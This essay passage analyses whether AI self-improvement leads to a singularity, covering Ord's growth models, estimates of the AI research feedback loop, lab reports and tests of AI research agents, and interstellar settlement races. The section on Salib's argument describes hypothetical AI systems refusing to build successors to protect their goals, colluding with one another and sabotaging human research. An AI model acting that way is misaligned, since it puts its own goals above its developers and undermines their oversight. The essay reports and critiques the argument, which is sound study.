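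Even in continuous models, super-exponential growth need not be singular. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A), so the total time from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so growth is singular. If f(A) = A·log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. This might happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the workforce grew. Ord considers such cases a narrow exception in continuous models, but they become common when improvement comes in rounds.

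Suppose each round takes one year and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3 million. If capability instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity by the end of the first year. No rule can produce infinite capability by any date when rounds are of equal length, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then and each adds a finite amount.

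The rounds must therefore get shorter. Ord calls the length of round n its *generation time*, Tₙ, and writes ΔAₙ for the capability gained in that round. He proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher known for his paradoxes, because it lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The proof first shows that each condition is necessary. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and if the gains have a finite total, capability never passes that total. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date and carry capability past every finite level.

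If rounds shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. Suppose round n takes Tₙ = 1/n years. The first 10,000 rounds take less than ten years, but the total time is still infinite, so capability never reaches infinity in finite time, even if each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. If Tₙ = 1/n^1.01 instead, the total time is finite, about 100 years, and capability reaches infinity by then even if round n adds only 1/n.

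Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects that if self-improvement takes off at all, growth will by default be super-exponential without reaching infinity.

In Solomonoff's case, computing speed doubles in each round, and the rounds take 2 years, then 1, then ½ and so on. If no round can take less than an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks, that limit first matters in the sixth round, which would otherwise take a sixteenth of a year.

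| Time | Speed with no floor | Speed with a floor of ⅛ year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.875 years | 32 | 32 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 16,384 |
| 6 years | – | about 4.2 million |

After year four there are eight doublings a year, so speed rises 256-fold annually and is still finite at every date.

However, if 256-fold growth a year carried over into technology generally, it would be a singularity by any ordinary standard. Ord's theorem rules out the infinity but not a break with all earlier trends. Whether such a break happens depends on how short a round can be and how much each round gains. If no round could take less than two years, Solomonoff's model would just be Moore's law.

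Ord points out that the rounds vary widely in length. Finding a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while developing better training methods takes months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects this fast loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model doesn't change.

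He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would start out exponential, at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened each round of research. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a faster rate, and then level off as capability neared its limit.

### What could stop the climb

Ord lists several places where that limit might lie. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game stacked against it and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Intelligence may also depend on resources. The solar system has one of the Galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed many stars would have to wait for slow expansion through space.

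Other limits could come sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm for the same hardware. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. The first self-improving system may have flaws that stall it early. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to perfect rationality, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

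Ord doesn't find any of this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster but left the curve otherwise unchanged, each year would bring a decade of progress, which he thinks could already be dangerous. The bottleneck example allows exactly this speed-up when nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous.

People living through such growth would find it hard to tell whether it was leading to a singularity. Suppose capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. In the power-law model, a rising growth rate means that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Whether growth is singular depends on its entire future course, because a later slowdown or speed-up can prevent or cause a singularity.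 Even precise measurements of returns over a limited period are therefore only weak evidence.

This makes a singularity hard to detect with a test. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which uses the word in its mathematical sense, proposes tests based on records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. Such records can show past growth, but projecting it forward requires an assumption about the shape of the curve or the limits ahead. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since these show how much shorter the rounds could still get.

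### Would an AI build its own successor?

All of these models assume that an AI able to build a better AI will do so. Chalmers named lack of motivation as one of the most likely obstacles, and Salib gives a reason to expect it. A more capable AI with different goals could threaten its maker, whether human or AI. An AI that cannot *align* its successor, or ensure that it shares its maker's goals, therefore has reason not to build one. Salib talks about what an AI fears or wants as shorthand for how a system that plans towards goals would act.

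Developers train many AI systems with an objective function, a formula that scores their behaviour. An AI that reused its formula to train another AI might not pass on its own goals, because training can produce goals that differ from the formula. Salib describes an AI that earned reward for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

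In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might end up with the goal of bending metal, while a successor trained with the same reward formula might end up with the goal of casting it. The first AI would then have built a stronger rival for the world's metal. It couldn't just copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret. Copying the whole system exactly would avoid retraining, but if its goal was "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy would compete with it.

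Whether AI systems would choose to improve themselves depends on the order in which they acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI and aligning the result. Salib thinks each is harder than the one before. GPT-4 could already explain the danger, but few people can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, an AI would see the risk before it could build a successor, and would hold back until it could do so safely. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". In some other orders, AI learns alignment before it can improve itself, and would then improve itself as soon as it could. But if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it first.

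Salib also considers whether competition would force AI systems to improve anyway. He thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code and there may be very few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research to prevent a superintelligence.

The argument is sound for an independent agent that has stable goals, knows it cannot pass them on and controls what happens next. Few routes to superintelligence involve such an agent. Companies decide whether to train a new model, and Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves. He also thinks rivalry between laboratories and countries pushes them to continue despite the risk. His argument does not cover narrow systems that have no model of their own goals, though he calls their use in AI research a serious danger. Drexler's services could be such systems, and the argument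 gives no reason why they would not improve one another.

Even an agent of the kind Salib's argument requires might go ahead with self-improvement. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expected to be replaced anyway would lose little by helping to build its successor, and could gain some influence over the successor's goals. Salib also treats alignment as something an AI either has or hasn't solved. But a small upgrade might greatly increase an AI's abilities with only a slight risk of changing its goals, and an AI could accept many such upgrades. Where his argument does hold, people and their tools would have to do the work without AI agents, which might delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

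## What AI research in 2025 and 2026 shows about the feedback loop

Companies already use AI systems to build their successors. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk made much the same claim. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which reported both remarks, defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. That is a low bar, since computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. It is harder to determine whether AI now contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating.

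### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) attempt a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI systems alone can keep speeding up progress while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Even automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this if diminishing returns were steep enough.

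In their model, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if that product is above 1.

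They set the return on research at 1, meaning that 1 percent more research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent, because both have been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They find almost no evidence on how much capable AI adds to research, so they calculate how much it would have to add to keep the loop from weakening with each cycle. Those 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by at least another 1 percent, which is about 15 percent per point.

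Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The company would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding assistant, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6.

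| Speed-up since February 2025 | Gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times (METR's survey of technical workers) | 2 to 4% |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% |
| about 10 times (needed for self-sustaining acceleration) | 15% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making people faster speeds up only part of research, because experiments also need computing power. Both points suggest the loop is weaker than 0.6.

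Other assumptions would make the feedback loop look stronger. The paper lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. All else equal, that would roughly double the return on research and cut the threshold to about 7 percent, which the Anthropic figure would exceed. The calculation also averages over more than a year, during which AI's contribution has probably risen. It is also imprecise because the staff were talking about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

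A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to do one of them with almost none. The total computing power needed falls by almost half, but the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow capabilities, such as writing efficient code, where a program can check the result. AI could then get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy rose much more slowly.

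The 15 percent threshold also leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. This loop could keep AI progress accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak. But power supplies and local politics may limit it. Opposition from residents helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the laboratories report

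Most figures on AI's share of AI research come from the companies that build AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, meaning that its systems completed that work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates.

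The share of work AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. If AI finished 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be smaller if AI mostly does tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, or larger if it also helps people with the other 74 percent.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. It also reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth is better evidence than a survey because computing power is expensive and the company could have used it for something else, but if the share started out tiny, it may still be small.

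Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. If that result holds up outside the company, it matters more than the amount of code, because many people expect choosing what to try next to be the hardest part of research for AI.

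### A test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this from outside the laboratories in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it was built for.

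An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task with little help, tried to answer each question and write a paper. The original findings were not online, so the agent could not look up the answer. The original authors then graded its paper as they would any conference submission. Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for experiments and full web access.

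The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed AI researchers and policy specialists beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small, sometimes hand-made datasets, and left more than half of their credit unspent. None of their own reviews recommended accepting the papers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same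 failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, but it still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

The more serious limit is that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. AI agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where the goal is just to improve a number. If most progress comes from work like this, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still drive a strong feedback loop. If it depends on new ideas, the agents' poor judgement would leave a slow step in the loop, of the kind that ends a growth spurt.

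Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help close the gap. If the reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better agents. But both papers in the test were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Where researchers disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others came from industry or nonprofit organisations. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

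They mostly agreed that AI would first move from coding assistant to collaborator to independent researcher. But people at the leading companies tended to see a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. The academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought having ideas would be harder for AI. Two of them thought that producing many ideas is easy and recognising the good ones is hard. The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' test fit that description well.

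The divide may reflect incentives as much as evidence. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank.

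The interviews are weak evidence of how common either view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many participants through personal contacts. The answers are also a year old. One participant at a leading company named tasks that take a person 40 hours as a milestone. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was beating human researchers who had 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems, though agents still failed at open-ended ones.

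### What the capability trends can show

An intelligence explosion should eventually show up in measures of what AI can do. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly steadily since 2024, by about 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. This steady rise already reflects exponential growth in the resources behind it. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of training computation or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so 14 points a year corresponds to about three doublings a year.

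Much of that probably comes from spending. Computation used in training has long grown by four to five times a year, which would add 9 or 10 points a year even if algorithms didn't improve. Figures since 2024 are scarce, so the current amount could differ. The feedback loop could therefore be getting stronger while the index stays steady, if some other source of progress is slowing down. It is equally possible that AI's help has so far only made up for ideas getting harder to find.

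METR's time horizons look more dramatic. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take a person several months. But one speedup doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up, and new training methods or larger budgets could have caused it without AI systems helping with the research. METR also warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

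So neither trend confirms a coming singularity or excludes one, because singular growth and slower growth look alike at first.

Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. That is a different event from growth tripling, since such a system might still improve slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

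### What Hinton, Bengio and others claimed

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Greek news site InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

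Their claim is more cautious than their warnings to governments might suggest. They write that automating AI research has so far sped it up too little to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to the point where it would. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Eth and Davidson, whose estimates support the case for a singularity, are also co-authors.

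The paper's own calculation assumes full automation. In the simplest model, the strength of the loop then equals the return on research. With the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assume, even full automation would leave progress exactly on the dividing line. Hinton and colleagues use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, although the 90 percent range extends below 1 in two of them. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

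In Jones's equation, the return on research is λ/β, but the speed at which progress accelerates depends on λ − β. The calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done, which Jones's model rules out by keeping λ at or below 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the return is again about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up takes a little over two and a half years, which would still be a dramatic change.

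The authors also accept that a shortage of computing power could prevent a software explosion. The limited data available suggest that an explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It may be possible if small experiments can reliably predict the results of large ones. They consider the evidence mixed and ask for more.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

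The companies hold most of the missing data. The most useful figure would be how much research productivity rises from one model to the next. A company could give similar teams different models and the same computing budget, then measure their progress instead of asking how productive they feel. A gain that stayed well above 15 percent per index point would support the case for self-sustaining acceleration, at least while it lasted. A gain that stayed at 2 or 3 percent would suggest that people and computing power still determine how fast research moves.

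Companies could also publish the share of their research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues reason that if a company spends its money well, this share shows how much its research depends on them. Older estimates imply that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. For one point to add 15 percent to total research effort, AI researchers would then have to account for at least half of research spending. No laboratory has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, which suggests a weaker loop than the staff survey does.

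A laboratory could also test whether experiments are the bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. If extra researchers achieved little without extra computing power, millions of automated ones would probably achieve little too. Ord suggests that companies report generation times, which would also help because a training run alone can take three months or more.

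*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes testing more directly whether each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. Faster progress alone isn't enough evidence, because adding people and computers can speed up progress even while each improvement gets harder. If work is measured in computing time, the threshold is the factor of two from Eth and Davidson's example.

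## Whether spreading through the universe depends on a singularity

To settle other stars, a civilisation needs ships that survive the trip, energy to launch them, and a way to build more ships on arrival. It also has to last long enough to develop all this. None of these obviously requires a singularity, and the best-known proposals for crossing the Galaxy rely on fairly modest technology.

### Crossing the Galaxy with slow ships

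Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, assumed ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, takes 88 years. Travellers might spend it in suspended animation, or raise children and grandchildren on board. If the ship ran on nuclear fusion and a third of the energy released went into its motion, it would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Settlers would go first to the 100 nearest stars, and their colonies would later send out more expeditions. Hart calculated that without pauses they would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony paused for about the length of a voyage before sending out ships, the crossing would take roughly twice as long.

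In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the settlers with *von Neumann probes*, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they find and send the copies on to other stars. He assumed machines about as intelligent as humans and rockets like those of his day, and thought the probes could fill the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. He also thought they removed the main objection to interstellar probes, their expense. In a passage that the website Centauri Dreams (2026) quotes, he says a civilisation need only build enough probes to make sure that one of them copies itself in another solar system, since the rest would cost it nothing.

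The astronomers William Newman and Carl Sagan replied that expansion could be far slower. Their 1981 paper *Galactic civilizations* treats settlement as diffusion, which the astronomer Frank Drake (1985) compared to the spreading of a gas. Each world supports a limited population, and people leave when it gets crowded. If the population grows slowly, colonies rarely need to found new ones, so the frontier moves much more slowly than the ships. With some plausible growth rates, settlers would need longer than the age of the Galaxy to cross it. According to the magazine Nautilus, Newman and Sagan also argued that a civilisation cannot be both long-lived and quick to expand, so the fast ones die out before they can settle the Galaxy.

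If Newman and Sagan are right, expansion depends on population growth over a very long period, not on a burst of invention. But their model assumes that people move to the next world only when the last one is full, and self-copying probes wouldn't wait for that. Eric Jones simulated settlement in 1981 and found that the frontier advanced quickly. The motion of stars can also help settlement spread. Centauri Dreams reports a simulation by Wright and colleagues in which settlers on a star from the Galaxy's outer halo reach another star far from existing settlements, and a second frontier spreads from there. Even very slow ships eventually fill the simulated galaxy.

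According to the forum post *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because copying errors might produce probes that destroyed their makers or turned everything they found into more probes. This reason not to expand applies whether a civilisation grows quickly or slowly. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, thinks the debate between Sagan and Tipler had no clear winner.

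### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how people could send probes to every galaxy within range. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task humans can do. Since nature contains both self-replicators and intelligence, they expect people to develop artificial versions of both "over the next few millennia". That is plenty of time to develop them without a singularity.

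Each probe carries a *replicator*, the part that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds everything else. Armstrong and Sandberg guess that it would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and arms, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a 1980 design that used much more conservative technology.

The energy would come from a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate mirrors and collectors in orbit around the Sun. Robots would take Mercury apart to build it. They would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels to power the mining, turn the rock into collectors, and use the power from those to mine faster. Even if each batch of rock took five years to become working collectors, the robots would use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

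The swarm would then power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so a probe would need fuel only to slow down. Each probe would fly straight to its own galaxy and build a new swarm there, which would launch probes to the surrounding stars. Because nearly every target would get a direct launch, two or three rounds of copying could settle every star within reach. This would avoid Newman and Sagan's slow frontier and leave few chances for copying errors to build up.

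| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

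The probe masses are for the small replicator, and the launch times assume that the whole swarm is used only for the launches. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If a probe travelling at 99 percent of light speed hits a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram, the collision releases as much energy as a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would multiply the exponent by ten and raise the number to about 700 trillion. They say leaving the Local Group would then become "problematic". But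 at half the speed of light the formula gives fewer than two probes per galaxy, so ten times the dust would require about a thousand at most. Launching them would take roughly ten days instead of half an hour.

The probe's required mass is just as sensitive to the rocket's efficiency. They assume that a fission rocket extracts 90 percent of the theoretically available energy, while today's reactors might extract a little over half. If the rocket were half as efficient as they assume, launching a 30-gram replicator at half the speed of light would require a probe of almost 10,000 tonnes, up from about 31. Even then, launching would take only about six days with a whole star's energy available.

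It seems more doubtful that anyone could build such a small replicator, or that it would still work after drifting through space for billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg think that if the replicator's contents can stay inert between stars, they can probably stay inert between galaxies too. If they can't, faster growth wouldn't help. Higher speeds would shorten the trips, but slow probes could still spread between galaxies. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping in which they do so at a tenth of the speed of light.

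The plan for Mercury includes something like a singularity, but it would also work at a much slower pace. Going from one square kilometre of panels to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. To finish in 31 years, the power supply would have to double every seven months on average, and no economy has ever grown that fast. If the power supply grew by 2 percent a year instead, each doubling would take 35 years and the whole swarm would take about 1,900 years.

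### What a delay costs

Light sent now covers one light year in its first year, so leaving a year later shortens the 16.5-billion-light-year radius of the reachable universe by one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, which makes the proportional loss in volume three times as large:

3 / 16.5 billion = about 1 part in 5.5 billion per year.

| Reason for the delay | Length of the delay | Share of reachable volume lost |
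|---|---|---|
| A thousand years of slower progress | 1,000 years | 2 parts in 10 million |
| Building the swarm at 2% growth a year | 1,900 years | 3.5 parts in 10 million |
| Launching the heaviest fusion probes | up to 11,400 years | 2 parts in a million |
| Starting 100 million years after a rival | 100 million years | about 2% |
| Filling the Galaxy first, at Tipler's pace | 300 million years | about 5% |

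Slow growth therefore hardly changes how much of the universe Earth can reach. If probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass, travelling at 51 percent of light speed instead of 50 would make up for a delay of about 320 million years.

A probe can travel farther by stopping along the way. As it coasts, it loses speed relative to the galaxies around it because space is expanding. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86 percent farther if it stopped every billion years to gather resources and set off again at its original speed. It could then reach more than six times as much volume.

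The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody ever sets out. If civilisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent collapse each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, and waiting that long would be a terrible choice. But it isn't clear that slower growth would increase the total risk. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are a danger every year, which is a reason to leave early. If the main danger comes from new technologies, however, a slower civilisation faces the same inventions with more time to prepare for each. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation might need only a few decades to finish launching its probes once it has dangerous technologies.

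A delay could also let aliens reach some galaxies first. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away sets out when we do, and both sides travel at almost the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, they meet halfway. If we start a thousand years later, the meeting point moves 500 light years closer to Earth, a tiny fraction of the width of a galaxy. If we start 100 million years later, it moves 50 million light years closer, but we still get 450 million light years from Earth before meeting them.

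### Races between groups from the same planet

Rivals on Earth don't have this protection, because every galaxy is equally far from all of them. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and want as much of the universe as possible. In the simplest case, the group with more resources gets everything. It sends probes to every place its rival does and uses its extra energy to make them faster. He assumes that nobody can profitably take a place others have already settled. In this model even a small advantage is enough, so one group could pre-empt all the others without a singularity.

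A head start is worth surprisingly little if later probes are faster. For a destination L light years away, a group that leaves d years late still arrives first if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

where v₁ is the speed of the early probes and v₂ the speed of the late ones, both as fractions of light speed. If the destination is a billion light years away, probes that travel at 80 percent of light speed can leave up to 750 million years after probes that travel at 50 percent and still win. At 99 against 98 percent, they can leave about 10 million years later. The formula ignores the expansion of space, but it shows why Sandberg thinks rational rivals might wait until their technology has stopped improving. By then the richer group has the advantage again, which gives the weaker one a reason to launch early and in secret.

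The weaker group could also concentrate its energy on a few targets and send faster probes there. This works only if it keeps the plan secret or chooses its targets unpredictably. Otherwise, the richer group can do the same and still win, though it would have to leave some other targets for later. Dust and radiation also set a maximum practical speed. Once both groups can reach it, extra energy no longer makes probes faster, and the outcome of each launch depends on whose probe happens to survive the journey.

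A group could also collect more resources nearby before heading for distant targets. In Sandberg's example, one group sends probes at 83 percent of light speed to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive in about 240 years. The other group can reach only 55 percent, which would take about 360 years. If it first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources, it arrives before its rival, at best after 214 years. But Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that turning a new star system's resources into launch power takes about 40 years, which is as long as the group can wait and still arrive first. The strategy works much better over millions of light years, where a few decades make no difference. Sandberg points out that the richer group could also gather resources first, and would be making a serious mistake if it didn't.

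Even a very weak group might escape with a few probes. If the probes travelled close enough to light speed towards the edge of the reachable universe, nobody who noticed too late could catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a dominant group might therefore fill the universe with "police probes", even if it had no other use for the territory.

### Whether explosive growth could give one group a lasting lead

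How capability grows determines how unequal the groups are when the race begins. Suppose two groups follow the power law dA/dt = A^r, where A is capability, and one is initially 10 percent more capable. If r is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 5 percent after 4.8 years. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the lead stays at 10 percent. If r is 1.2, the leader is 24 times as capable as its rival after 4.8 years, and its capability becomes infinite in the model about five weeks before its rival's does. A small lead becomes overwhelming only when growth is super-exponential, assuming the groups don't trade or learn from each other.

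Fast exponential growth can have a similar effect when groups compete for something limited. If two groups took Mercury apart at the average pace in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, but one began a year earlier, it would have more than three times as many collectors when the planet ran out. At 2 percent growth a year, the same head start would give it a lead of only 2 percent. In Sandberg's model either lead is enough to win, but rivals could overturn a 2 percent lead by forming an alliance or working a little harder, while a threefold lead in solar energy would be much harder to overcome.

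There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would get such a lead. Rivals can copy, buy or steal technology, which narrows a gap that would otherwise widen. They would also know the stakes, so they would be unlikely to let a competitor start a year ahead. A group might try to hide its swarm by calling it an asteroid mine, but it would have to keep up the pretence while its power supply kept doubling. The swarm would consist of thin mirrors in known orbits, which a much weaker enemy could shatter. This vulnerability might deter the leader from claiming everything, or give it a reason to disarm everyone else first.

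A lead in technology may not last either, because progress eventually runs into physical limits and those who are behind catch up. A lead in energy or territory can last longer, because rivals with the same technology cannot use new inventions to catch up with a leader that already holds most of the collectors around the Sun. To create such a lead, an intelligence explosion would have to last long enough for the leader to turn better designs into mines, collectors and launchers, and construction may be the slowest part of the process.

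Before anyone leaves, groups could also agree on how to divide the universe. Sandberg warns that such rules need to be in place early, because nobody can enforce them once the settlers are too far apart to contact each other. With slow growth, people could spend a thousand years negotiating and lose almost nothing. In an intelligence explosion, a group that expected to be far ahead within a few months would have little reason to negotiate.

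## The view that nobody else is within reach

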